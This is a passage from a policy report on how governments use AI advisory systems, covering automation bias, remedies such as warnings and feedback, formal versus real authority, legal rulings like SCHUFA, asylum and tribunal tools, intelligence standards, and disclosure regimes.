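Blame can also make officials rely too little on machine advice. If newspapers attack an official for following a system that was wrong, colleagues may start to ignore the system even when it is right. Hill cites experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and others in which people gave advice more weight because they believed it came from an algorithm. Officials may therefore rely on machine advice too much or too little, and an institution has to measure which is true of its own staff.

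Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their results don't establish how working with AI affects people's ability to learn or retain skills. The experiment with radiologists gives some reason for concern, because the very experienced ones resisted wrong suggestions best and had presumably acquired that ability by reading many mammograms themselves. An official who reads summaries for five years gets less practice at finding the decisive line in a 50-page file. However, the experiment compared different radiologists instead of following the same ones over time, so it can't show that skill fades. Those who became very experienced may always have been better than those who left.

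If such a loss cut the share of the system's errors that the official catches from 30 to 10 per cent, the official would be right about 76 + 2 = 78 of the invented complaints, and the pair would do worse than the system alone. That is still well above the 70 the official got right before the system arrived, so comparing the result with the old ones would hide the decline. New staff, who have never worked without the system, may not have the skill to begin with. An agency could protect this skill by having every official decide some cases from the full record and comparing those decisions from year to year.

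### Which remedies work

Training is the most common remedy, but it isn't sufficient. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed many of the planted errors. There was no untrained group for comparison, so nobody can say how many more they would have followed without the training.

Specific warnings have better support. In a later trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different families supplied the ratings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The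 confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. If the two trials are comparable, a 7.6-point gain would offset about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the earlier trial.

The warnings worked at least partly by adding information, since each light showed the physician which recommendation to examine. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" on every page doesn't do this. If all the models miss the same fact, however, the light will be green, and an official may check even less than without it. The trial couldn't fully test this weakness.

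Explanations have produced mixed results. The 2024 analysis found that they did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats for LLM advice on radiology cases. Physicians who saw the LLM's reasoning step by step were 12.2 per cent more accurate than those without an LLM, and 7.2 per cent more accurate than those who saw its answer without an explanation. A list of possible diagnoses worked less well than step-by-step reasoning.

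A likely reason for the disagreement is that explanations help only readers who can tell a good one from a bad one. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included experiments with outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case. When people received explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, the pairs did better than that partner by 0.30, but the credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. Without explanations, feedback made little difference.

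None of those studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the pattern. But the idea is plausible, because someone who never learns the right answer can't find out which explanations to believe. Most experiments also gave people a single session with no practice, so they may underestimate what a team could achieve after months together. But many officials don't learn for years, if ever, whether they were right to renew a contract or refuse a claim, so their situation may be closer to the experiments without feedback.

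Links from a summary to its sources make each statement faster to check, though they don't show what the summary left out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This supports links only indirectly, because they help only if people use them to check. A ministry could measure whether officials do so by recording how often they open the links and by planting a few false statements in test summaries.

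Another common proposal is for officials to form their own view before they see the system's. This prevents the advice from directing their attention and leaves a record of what they would have decided alone. An agency could use those records to replace the invented numbers in the table with real ones. But neither of the trials with planted errors tested this order of work, and it requires officials to read the case file first, which takes up the time a summary is supposed to save. Asking officials to do this in one case out of ten would keep most of the time saving and still show how much the advice changes their decisions.

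Dividing the work between the person and the AI may help more than changing what appears on the screen. In the 2026 analysis, pairs came closer to synergy when each handled a different part of the task. The health ministry's system, for example, could count late ambulances across two years of complaints while the official reads the inspection report and the union's letter. Usually both judge the whole case, and when they disagree the official has to guess which is right. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 finding as exploratory, because tasks that are easy to divide may also differ in other ways. Only three experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to settle the question.

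An institution can also create the feedback that its work doesn't provide. Each week, staff could add an old case with a known answer and a planted error to each official's work, then tell the official what the error was. This would give each official about 50 tests a year. Someone who catches 15 of the 50 errors would learn that they miss most of them, and their manager would have evidence for lowering the target.

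## Who decides when a machine prepares the decision

An official who catches few of a system's errors still signs every decision. For example, only the official can renew an ambulance contract. But if the official nearly always follows the software's recommendation, the right to decide makes little difference to what happens.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A person can have one without the other. Aghion and Tirole point out that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

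Their model has a principal, who holds the right to choose a project, and an agent, who looks into the options and proposes one. Suppose the principal is a health official choosing a plan to improve a failing ambulance service, and the agent is an adviser. The plans look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. The official learns everything about the plans with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser learns everything with probability e.

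An informed official picks the plan they like best, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser is informed, the official approves the adviser's proposal, because it is probably better than doing nothing. This happens with probability (1 − E)e. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The table shows what might change when the ministry brings in an advisory system that is better informed than the old adviser, and the official reads less as a result.

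| | Human adviser | Advisory system |
|---|---|---|
| Official is informed (E) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Adviser is informed (e) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Official's own choice prevails | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Adviser's proposal prevails | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Nothing happens | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The official has exactly the same formal authority in both columns, but the adviser's proposal prevails three times as often in the second.

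This can happen even if the official is not lazy. Suppose the official's favourite plan is worth 1 to them and the adviser's favourite is worth 0.8 on average, because their aims only partly overlap. An informed official gets 1 and an uninformed one gets 0.8e on average, so becoming informed is worth 1 − 0.8e, which is less when the adviser is better. It is worth 0.6 with the human adviser and 0.28 with the system. If the effort of reading counts as a loss of E²/2, the official does best to stop at E = 0.6 with the human adviser and E = 0.28 with the system, which is close to the table.

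Losing real authority can leave the official better off. The average value of the outcome is E + 0.8(1 − E)e, which rises from 0.76 to 0.80, and the official also spends less time reading. But if the adviser's favourite plan is worth only 0.5 to the official, the average falls from 0.70 to about 0.62. The official is better off only if that plan is worth more than about 0.7 to them, and an official who reads less has fewer chances to discover that it is worth less than that.

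Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate, including overload and urgent deadlines. They observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An official who first sees the summary an hour before the deadline is in much the same position.

An uninformed principal still has some power. If the adviser can prove facts about the plans, the principal can withhold approval until the adviser's evidence rules out the worst plan. An official without time to read the whole ambulance file could refuse to sign until the system produces every passage about faults that could kill a patient, and then read only those passages. This protects patients only from dangers the official thinks to ask about.

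### Where an AI adviser departs from the model

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser has a stake in the outcome, such as a better career or an easier job. A human adviser who expects the boss to overrule them puts less work into the proposal. An overloaded boss therefore loses control but gets more work from the adviser, which Aghion and Tirole find can leave the boss better or worse off. How thoroughly an LLM prepares a summary doesn't depend on whether the official will check every line or ignore it, so the official gets no extra effort from it by reading less. The staff who write its prompts and edit its output may still do less work if they expect to be overruled.

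The model also assumes that an uninformed adviser admits it, but an LLM that has missed the decisive passage may still recommend a plan. If the system in the table always recommends something, its proposal is adopted whenever the official is uninformed, which is 70 per cent of the time instead of 63. In the extra seven cases out of a hundred, the official approves a proposal made without the necessary information.

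An official who has read a summary that omits the decisive fact may still feel fully informed, whereas the model assumes that officials know whether they are informed. Suppose that officials feel informed in 30 per cent of cases, but in a third of those they have relied on the system's summary alone. They then have independent knowledge in 20 per cent of cases, and the system's material determines the decision in the other 80 per cent.

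The model exaggerates the adviser's power in one respect, because real officials usually know part of the file and can still recognise an absurd proposal. The numbers in the table illustrate how control can shift without any change in the rules, but nobody has measured E and e in a ministry.

### Does a signature keep the decision human?

Institutions usually answer worries about control by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must act before an AI output takes effect. The argument behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

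1. A person signs the decision.
2. That person could have decided otherwise.
3. That person had the material needed to see why they should.
4. Therefore the decision is that person's own.

An official normally signs the decision, which gives courts, superiors and the people affected somebody to question. But an official can sign a page without reading it, so the signature alone is weak evidence of who controlled the result.

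The second premise is true if it means that the official had the legal power to decide differently. In practice, using that power can be burdensome. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who loses something by reversing a subordinate's decision, and who therefore reverses it only when the gain from the better option is larger than the loss. If a system has drafted a refusal letter and a different decision would mean spending an hour writing a new one, a busy official may let a slightly wrong draft stand.

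Counting how often officials disagree with a system doesn't show whether they were free to disagree. If the system is right in 95 cases out of 100, an official who independently judges every case correctly will agree with it 95 times, while one who signs blindly will agree 100 times. A manager who sees only the agreement rate could easily mistake one official for the other.

A better test changes the system's output and leaves the record unchanged. Staff could take old asylum cases and give two groups of caseworkers the same full transcripts, but remove a decisive fact from one group's summaries. A summary adds no evidence to the transcript, so the two groups should reach the same decisions if they weigh the transcript itself. Any consistent difference would show that caseworkers had relied on the summary instead. The test is less informative for forecasts, because a good forecast is itself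 evidence, and an official may be right to change their mind when it changes.

The third premise is the weakest. Because of uncertainty absorption, a doubt that should have stopped a decision can disappear before it reaches the executive who signs, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, meaning the difference between the grounds the decision needs and the grounds that the person authorising it can see, understand and challenge.

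Explaining how the model works doesn't necessarily close this gap, because a manager can still cut the caveats from the output of a perfectly explainable system. An executive may have most of what they need from an opaque system if its test results, limits and uncertainties reach them intact. Hill offers no data on how often such uncertainties get lost, but an institution could look for the gap by asking officials, before they sign, to name the main assumption behind a recommendation and the page where they could check it.

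Caseworkers can open the transcript whenever they like, so a defender of the asylum summary tool might say that the third premise holds. This defence takes "had the material" to mean "had access to it", a standard that anyone with a key to the ministry's archive would meet for every decision the ministry makes.

If the second and third premises fail, the official is still responsible, because they chose not to read the file. The conclusion therefore combines two claims: that the official must answer for the decision, and that the decision expresses the official's judgement. The signature alone establishes the first. The shopkeeper who says that militiamen beat him needs the second to be true as well, because having somebody to blame after a wrong refusal doesn't protect him.

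### Ministers have always signed other people's papers

An obvious objection is that ministers have always based decisions on papers that others prepared, and nobody concludes that the officials who prepare them are the ones deciding. Hill accepts that the split between preparing a decision and authorising it is not unique to AI. If a minister may rely on a two-page brief by a junior official, it seems arbitrary to object when an LLM writes it.

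The reply refutes the view that people own a decision only if they have read everything, since no government could work that way. But the reply doesn't cover every use of an advisory system. The official who writes a minister's brief has normally read the file, and so can tell the minister, if asked, what the brief left out.

An asylum caseworker is in that official's position, not the minister's. If the caseworker interviewed the shopkeeper, the summary reminds them of what they heard. If they inherited the case from a colleague who has left, perhaps nobody still working on it has read the interview. The minister's example does not support relying on a summary in that situation.

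When an LLM summarises documents for officials, a decision can pass through the same number of people as before without any of them having read the source, which makes the change easy to miss. Without an LLM, an official might read an inspection report on ambulances and write a brief for the minister. With one, the LLM summarises the report, the official approves the summary and the minister signs, and neither person has read the report. An institution could require at least one named person to read the whole record before a serious decision. That person would save no reading time, but the people above them could still rely on a summary.

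### When a score is itself the decision

European judges have faced the same problem with credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the result to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

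The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score, that the lender made the decision later.

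The judges reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. They also reasoned that the score had a significant effect on the applicant, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to OQ as an automated decision. The lender couldn't explain it even if it had to, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene,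 to put one's case and to contest the result.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on the German court's factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might therefore count as a decision at a bank that refuses 98 of 100 low scorers but not at one that refuses 60. SCHUFA may not know how often a given bank refuses low scorers. A high refusal rate is imperfect evidence that a bank defers to the score, since a careful bank might have refused the same 98 people after reading their files.

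For an institution that uses risk scores, the ruling means that a signature offers little legal protection if the people who sign nearly always follow the score. However, the GDPR protects individuals, so it would apply to a paramedic's score but not to the ambulance company's. It is also unclear how the ruling would apply to summaries, which contain no result for an official to follow. The shopkeeper's summary, for example, could lead to a refusal without recommending one.

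### The AI Act and British data protection law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to what they are for. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities examine asylum applications and helping judges research and interpret facts and law, so a system can be high-risk even if a person makes every decision.

Article 6 makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A vendor might invoke it for a system that summarises interviews, arguing that the official assesses the claim afterwards. But a summary that omits the shopkeeper's phone call can change the outcome of his case. The SCHUFA judges refused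 to treat a score as mere preparation when it largely settled the result. They were interpreting a different law, but the same reasoning would count against the vendor.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it. This supports the second premise of the human-in-the-loop argument and part of the third. But the article sets no minimum time for overseers to do this in each case. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and they don't bind British ministries.

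The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rule on automated decisions in Britain's own version of the GDPR, which it kept after leaving the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act lets institutions automate more decisions than before, provided that they inform people and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as the religious or political beliefs often involved in asylum claims.

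Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful", which ministers can partly define by regulation. An official who spends an hour on the transcript is clearly involved, unlike one who signs a list of fifty refusals without reading it. A caseworker who reads only a good summary and thinks about it before deciding falls in between. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

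### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson on the Home Office's two asylum tools. In their view, leaving the determination of asylum claims to AI would breach the European Convention on Human Rights, but using AI with proper safeguards and human review would not necessarily do so. Based on what they know of the tools, caseworkers still appear to exercise their own judgement.

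The law requires a caseworker to consider everything relevant, including the claimant's testimony, and the barristers' main objection is that having software process it isn't enough. A caseworker can use the summary if they also properly consider the whole transcript, but relying on the summary instead risks an unlawful decision if it left out something relevant. On this view, the shopkeeper could challenge a refusal if the caseworker never considered the phone call, even though the transcript was in the file.

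The barristers also argue that the ministry must investigate its tools before relying on them. Under the Tameside duty, British public bodies must make reasonable inquiries before they decide. According to the opinion, this means the ministry must measure how often the tools are wrong and how they affect the quality of decisions, and check whether they discriminate and whether something simpler would work. For example, the ministry could rewrite its country notes so that information is easier to find, or have software label the passages of a transcript that mention torture instead of summarising the transcript.

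Third, they argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know that AI is being used, and to see the summary so that they can correct it. The Home Office says it doesn't tell claimants because caseworkers must still review the full transcript. That reason has some force if caseworkers always do so carefully. Showing claimants the summary would also cause some delay, since many would need a translation and time to reply. But the summary is short, and claimants are the people most likely to spot its faults.

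The opinion was commissioned by a campaign group, relies on public information and has not been tested in court. Some of its factual claims are questionable. The barristers assume that the policy search tool gives no source references, but the Home Office's evaluation says that it does. They also say they can see no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material, yet they quote the ministry's statement that caseworkers must review the full transcript. Their point about enforcement is stronger. They know of no technical measure that ensures caseworkers consider all the material. They propose an audit trail of each step and software that makes caseworkers view the sources, though neither would prove that a caseworker had considered a page rather than just opened it.

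Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* reports that the Home Office has since confirmed it did not follow the government's AI Playbook, which calls for meaningful human control. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that the group says its opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" by claimants who believe AI played a part in their cases. But claimants who have not been told about the summary have little reason to suspect one exists.

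### Judges and Copilot

A claimant who loses can appeal to an immigration tribunal, where the judge may also be using AI. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges have been trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot and may use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. The tribunals have a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double that of a year earlier, and judges must give their decisions within two weeks of a hearing.

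| Judges may use Copilot to | Judges may not |
|---|---|
| Outline the case and index the evidence | Use it for analysis |
| Summarise the evidence and build a timeline | Pass responsibility for the judgment to it |
| List the disputed issues and fill in a decision template | |
| Check a decision for points it fails to address | |

The courts service describes the tool more narrowly, saying that it focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and doesn't contribute to analysing or balancing evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the training materials as Eastern Eye reports them, because a list of disputed issues is more than a transcript. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, who heads the tribunals, says that judges arrive at hearings better prepared because this work has already been done for them. The judiciary's general AI guidance of April 2025 also covers immigration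 judges, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Cross-jurisdictional materials*.

The arrangement depends on separating organising evidence, which Copilot may do, from weighing it, which it may not. The shopkeeper's case shows how hard this is. He told his interviewer that the men came "in March I think". Suppose his file also contains a doctor's letter of 20 April describing fresh bruises. A timeline might read "March: militia beat the appellant" and "20 April: doctor records fresh bruises". Both entries look accurate, but together they suggest that he lied about the beating. If the timeline included his "I think", the likelier explanation would be that he misremembered the month. A timeline can therefore affect whether the judge believes him even if it contains no analysis.

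A list of disputed issues can do the same. If it leaves out whether the police at home would protect him, the decision template may have no heading for that question, and a judge working to a two-week deadline may not add one.

Some tasks leave much less room for this. An index of every page mentioning the police still involves a choice of topics, but the judge then reads the man's own words. The kind of case matters too. In 2025 a tax judge, Christopher McNall, used AI to summarise the documents in *VP Evans v HMRC*. Legal Futures reported that he considered the case well suited to AI because it was a discrete question of case management. Both sides had set out their positions fully in writing, he had heard no evidence, and he didn't have to decide whether anybody was honest, which is often the deciding question in an asylum appeal.

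Judges have a safeguard that caseworkers lack, because the parties or their lawyers can correct a misunderstanding at a hearing. For this reason, the asylum opinion accepts that a summary could be invaluable to a judge managing a case with a mass of old correspondence. If the summary leaves out the shopkeeper's phone call, the shopkeeper's lawyer can point to it. This works less well if the shopkeeper has no lawyer, or if the lawyer never sees the summary and so doesn't know that the call is missing.

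An appeal is also less useful if the caseworker and the judge rely on summaries from similar software, because both summaries may leave out the same fact.

The most promising permitted use is the final check, because the judge has already reached a view and the software looks only for gaps. Eastern Eye's description suggests that the check may compare the decision with summaries of the evidence and submissions. If those summaries omit the phone call, the check will not catch a decision that ignores it. Checking the decision against the original documents would give the software a chance to find what both the summaries and the judge missed.

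## Rules and procedures that bind machine advice

The law may require an official to consider the whole record, but it seldom specifies how to check a summary or forecast, so institutions write their own procedures. Each procedure catches only some faults and uses up some of the attention that the advisory system frees.

| Procedure | Faults it can find | Faults it misses | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
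| References to the record | False statements, lost doubts | Omissions | Minutes per summary |
| Stated confidence | Doubts that would disappear on the way up | Misplaced confidence | Seconds for the reader, longer for the writer |
| Full reading of a random sample | Any common fault, including omissions | Most faults in individual cases | The full reading time for each sampled case |
| Second, independent summary | Omissions by one system | Omissions by both | Minutes per case |
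| Review by the person affected | Mistakes that harm that person | Mistakes in the person's favour | Little for the official, perhaps hours for the person |
| Public register | Systems that outsiders didn't know about | Mistakes in a particular case | Hours or days per system |
| Ban on AI-written documents | The model's errors in those documents | Errors in the AI research behind them | All the drafting time that AI would save |

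Like the Home Office's 203 checks, sampled readings can reveal a problem but protect few people. Suppose an office produces 100 summaries a week, 5 per cent of them omit a decisive fact, and a senior official checks five a week against the full record, at an hour each. Over a year the official finds about 13 of the roughly 260 omissions, and the other 247 or so go uncorrected. Sampling works less well for the items a filter discards, because so few of them are important.

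When the people affected review the summaries, every case gets checked, but they mostly look for mistakes that hurt them. The asylum-seeking shopkeeper would object if the summary left out the phone call, but he has less reason to object if it states as fact that his attackers were militia. Some institutions can't use this procedure at all. For example, an intelligence agency reporting on the militia won't ask its members to correct the report.

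### Intelligence analysis and Directive 203

Intelligence agencies have unusually detailed rules for the advice they give, and the policymakers who read that advice are badly placed to check it. They can't sit in on another country's deliberations the way a health official can visit an ambulance station. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an article in a CIA journal, therefore describes intelligence as a task in which decision-makers delegate both their senses and their sense-making to somebody else.

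The American rules followed a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which US agencies produced in October 2002. The estimate stated levels of confidence without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require in 2004 that somebody evaluate whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 set standards for this in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015.

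The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of "tradecraft", or analytic method, four of which directly concern the faults of a summary. Suppose an analyst has to judge whether the militia will attack polling stations next month.

- **Sourcing.** The analyst must describe the sources behind the judgement and what affects their quality, such as an informant's access and motives. If the informant heard about the attack from a cousin and wants a visa, the reader should know. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs the details. It requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source, according to pangearesearch, in *Show Your Work*.
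- **Uncertainty.** The analyst must choose from seven bands of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, for example, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. The analyst must also explain how much confidence the evidence deserves.
- **Assumptions.** The report must separate what sources reported from what the analyst assumed or concluded. If the judgement assumes that the militia's commander still controls his men, it must explain what follows if he doesn't.
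- **Alternatives.** The analyst must assess other plausible explanations, such as that the militia is only threatening an attack to win concessions. The report should also name signs that would change the assessment, such as the militia moving ammunition towards the towns.

The directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, because the two are easy to confuse. One can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign election may also give a candidate a 50 per cent chance, but with low confidence. A government that would act only if the chance were above 60 per cent has reason to wait for another report about the election, but not about the coin.

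These rules reduce uncertainty absorption by requiring analysts to state their doubts with their conclusions, but they don't eliminate it. A government that should close polling stations when the chance of an attack exceeds 70 per cent can't tell from the word "likely" whether the chance is that high. Enforcing the rules also requires staff. Every agency must train its analysts in the standards each year and review its products against them, and an independent official called an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

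### The CIA's first machine-written report

In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how it did so. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) mentions only that AI generated the report, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". The difference matters because an AI-written report that analysts check is much closer to ordinary practice than one that goes straight to a policymaker. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or identifies who checked it.

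Semafor reports that the agency plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. Defense One quotes Ellis saying the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Drafting key judgements is hard to separate from thinking, because the key judgements are the report's main conclusions. An analyst who starts from a draft saying that an attack is "likely" may edit the sentence without asking whether "unlikely" fits the evidence better. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Using AI to compare a finished draft with the standards is safer, for the same reason that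 the judges' final check with Copilot is.

### Which standards need an analyst

A machine-written report can meet several of the standards, and an agency can test whether it does. Software can attach an endnote to every judgement and check that the cited passage exists. It can use the seven probability terms consistently, and the agency can later count how many of the events it called "likely" happened. An LLM can also propose ten alternative explanations, though a person still has to decide which are plausible.

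Describing a source is harder for an LLM, because the case officer who met the informant may know that he exaggerates when he is short of money but may never have written it down. Confidence levels are also a problem, because ODNI ties them partly to the analyst's understanding of the topic, while an LLM can write "moderate confidence" because such reports usually contain the phrase. To find out whether the label means anything, the agency would have to compare how often judgements labelled high-confidence and low-confidence turned out to be right.

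Other safeguards depend on somebody who can answer questions. A policymaker who doubts the judgement about polling stations can ask the analyst whether she considered that the informant might be lying. The analyst can describe what she did and admit if she never thought of it. If an LLM made the judgement, its explanation may not reflect how it did so.

People misremember their reasons for a judgment, and software can keep better records. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished documents usually leave out the hypotheses and doubts an analyst considered. It proposes using AI tools to record each step in a log that others can search and audit. If a policymaker questions an assessment and the log shows that the system never retrieved a report on an informant's past lies, that record is a better answer than an analyst's memory. But the log can't fully explain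 why an LLM gave a document little weight, and someone needs time to read the log.

Using an LLM also creates a problem for independence from politics. A manager who wants a different conclusion from a human analyst has to persuade the analyst, who can refuse or complain to the ombuds. The manager can rerun an LLM without facing either obstacle. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of calling an attack "unlikely", ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one report that does (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The report the manager chooses may have flawless endnotes, so checking them would not reveal the selection. To prevent this, the agency could save every run and require each report to state how many there were.

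The CIA is still working out its rules. Ellis said analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article argues that agencies must redesign their standards because the existing ones were built "for human workflows". It also reports that some AI-generated products, apparently in imagery analysis, already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. In other cases, an analyst may receive an AI's findings in seconds, then wait days for other agencies to coordinate, check the sources and approve the product. Much of that delay is time people spend making sure someone can answer for the report, so an agency that shortens the delay should know which checks it is giving up.

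DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe has said the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. That is a reason to accept some errors, but the agency can correct its course only if it discovers those errors.

### Ireland's bans on AI-written documents

Several Irish departments do not allow AI to write official documents. The Irish Times reports that ministers described considerably different policies in answer to questions from Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament.

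| Department | Policy on AI |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Not for policy documents, speeches, answers to parliament or press releases |
| Health | No generative AI for official work without an approved business case |
| Public Expenditure | Background research allowed, but no generated material in memoranda for the government, speeches or answers to parliament |
| Transport | First drafts of some official documents allowed, but not answers to parliament |
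| Enterprise | Research, first drafts and support for decisions allowed |
| Children | Drafting allowed with human oversight, and staff must disclose generated content |

A ban on AI drafting keeps a model's invented facts out of the text and makes a person compose the argument, which may help them notice a gap in it. But it does little about AI advice the writer gets before drafting. Suppose an official at Public Expenditure asks an AI tool for background on the ambulance company, and the answer omits the failing brakes. If she then writes the memorandum herself, she obeys the rule, but the memorandum still omits the brakes, and its readers may trust it more because they know a person wrote it. Extending the disclosure rule at Children to cover background research would warn readers that she used AI.

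The differences between departments weaken the bans further, because officials share documents with each other. An official at Enterprise may send an AI-assisted draft to a colleague at Agriculture, who uses its figures in a speech that AI was not allowed to write. Bans also use up a lot of staff time, since the British Copilot users reported saving the most time on drafting. The extra time is easiest to justify for answers to parliament, which members use to hold ministers to account.

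### What a public register leaves out

Britain relies more on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what departments must publish about the algorithms they use, including AI. Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, has an entry. Such entries let researchers, journalists and campaigners ask about systems they might not otherwise have heard of.

A register has gaps even when every department complies. An entry describes a system, so the shopkeeper can't learn from it whether a caseworker used that system on his claim. The department also chooses how to describe its own tool. For example, readers of Consult's entry learn that the tool makes no policy decisions, but that statement doesn't show them that sorting can hide an important answer. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, an old entry may describe a system that no longer exists.

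A register entry can't include test results that the department doesn't have. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, writes that LLM output is hard to test even when retrieval supplies authoritative facts, especially if a public body has no set of questions with good answers to compare it with. She chairs a panel that advises the British government on AI but can't give assurance that departments use AI responsibly. The register therefore works best as a starting point for outsiders who have the time and skill to investigate.

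### A consultation in which staff read everything

The Australian government used AI to analyse responses to a consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, but people still read every response. According to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), staff removed identifying details, used AI to help summarise themes, and checked the output against the original submissions and an analysis done without AI. Respondents could opt out of AI processing.

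This procedure comes closest to catching what themes miss, because somebody would read the paramedic's warning about defibrillators whatever theme the AI put it under. But reading 5,000 answers at two minutes each takes staff 167 hours with or without AI, so the tool can save time only on later steps, such as sorting the answers and writing the report. If sorting by hand takes another minute per answer, the tool can save at most 83 hours there, minus the time staff spend checking its work.

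The government says the summaries helped staff identify themes more efficiently, but the OECD entry gives no figure for the hours saved. The entry lists privacy risks, unreliable software, unpredictable costs and dependence on technical specialists. The method suits a consultation with a few thousand responses better than the British water review, where reading all 50,000 responses at the same speed would have taken nearly 1,700 hours.

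### Checking at the time of use

If a department could prove in advance that its system summarises well, officials would have less to check. ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), published by Singapore's Civil Service College, argues that such proof is usually out of reach for summaries. The argument runs as follows:

1. A test in advance supports confidence only if the tested cases resemble the cases in use.
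2. What a good summary contains depends on the reader's purpose, which may change as the reader learns more.
3. Officials use the same LLM on many kinds of documents, for many purposes.
4. No set of tests can cover all these combinations, so officials need to check each summary when they use it.

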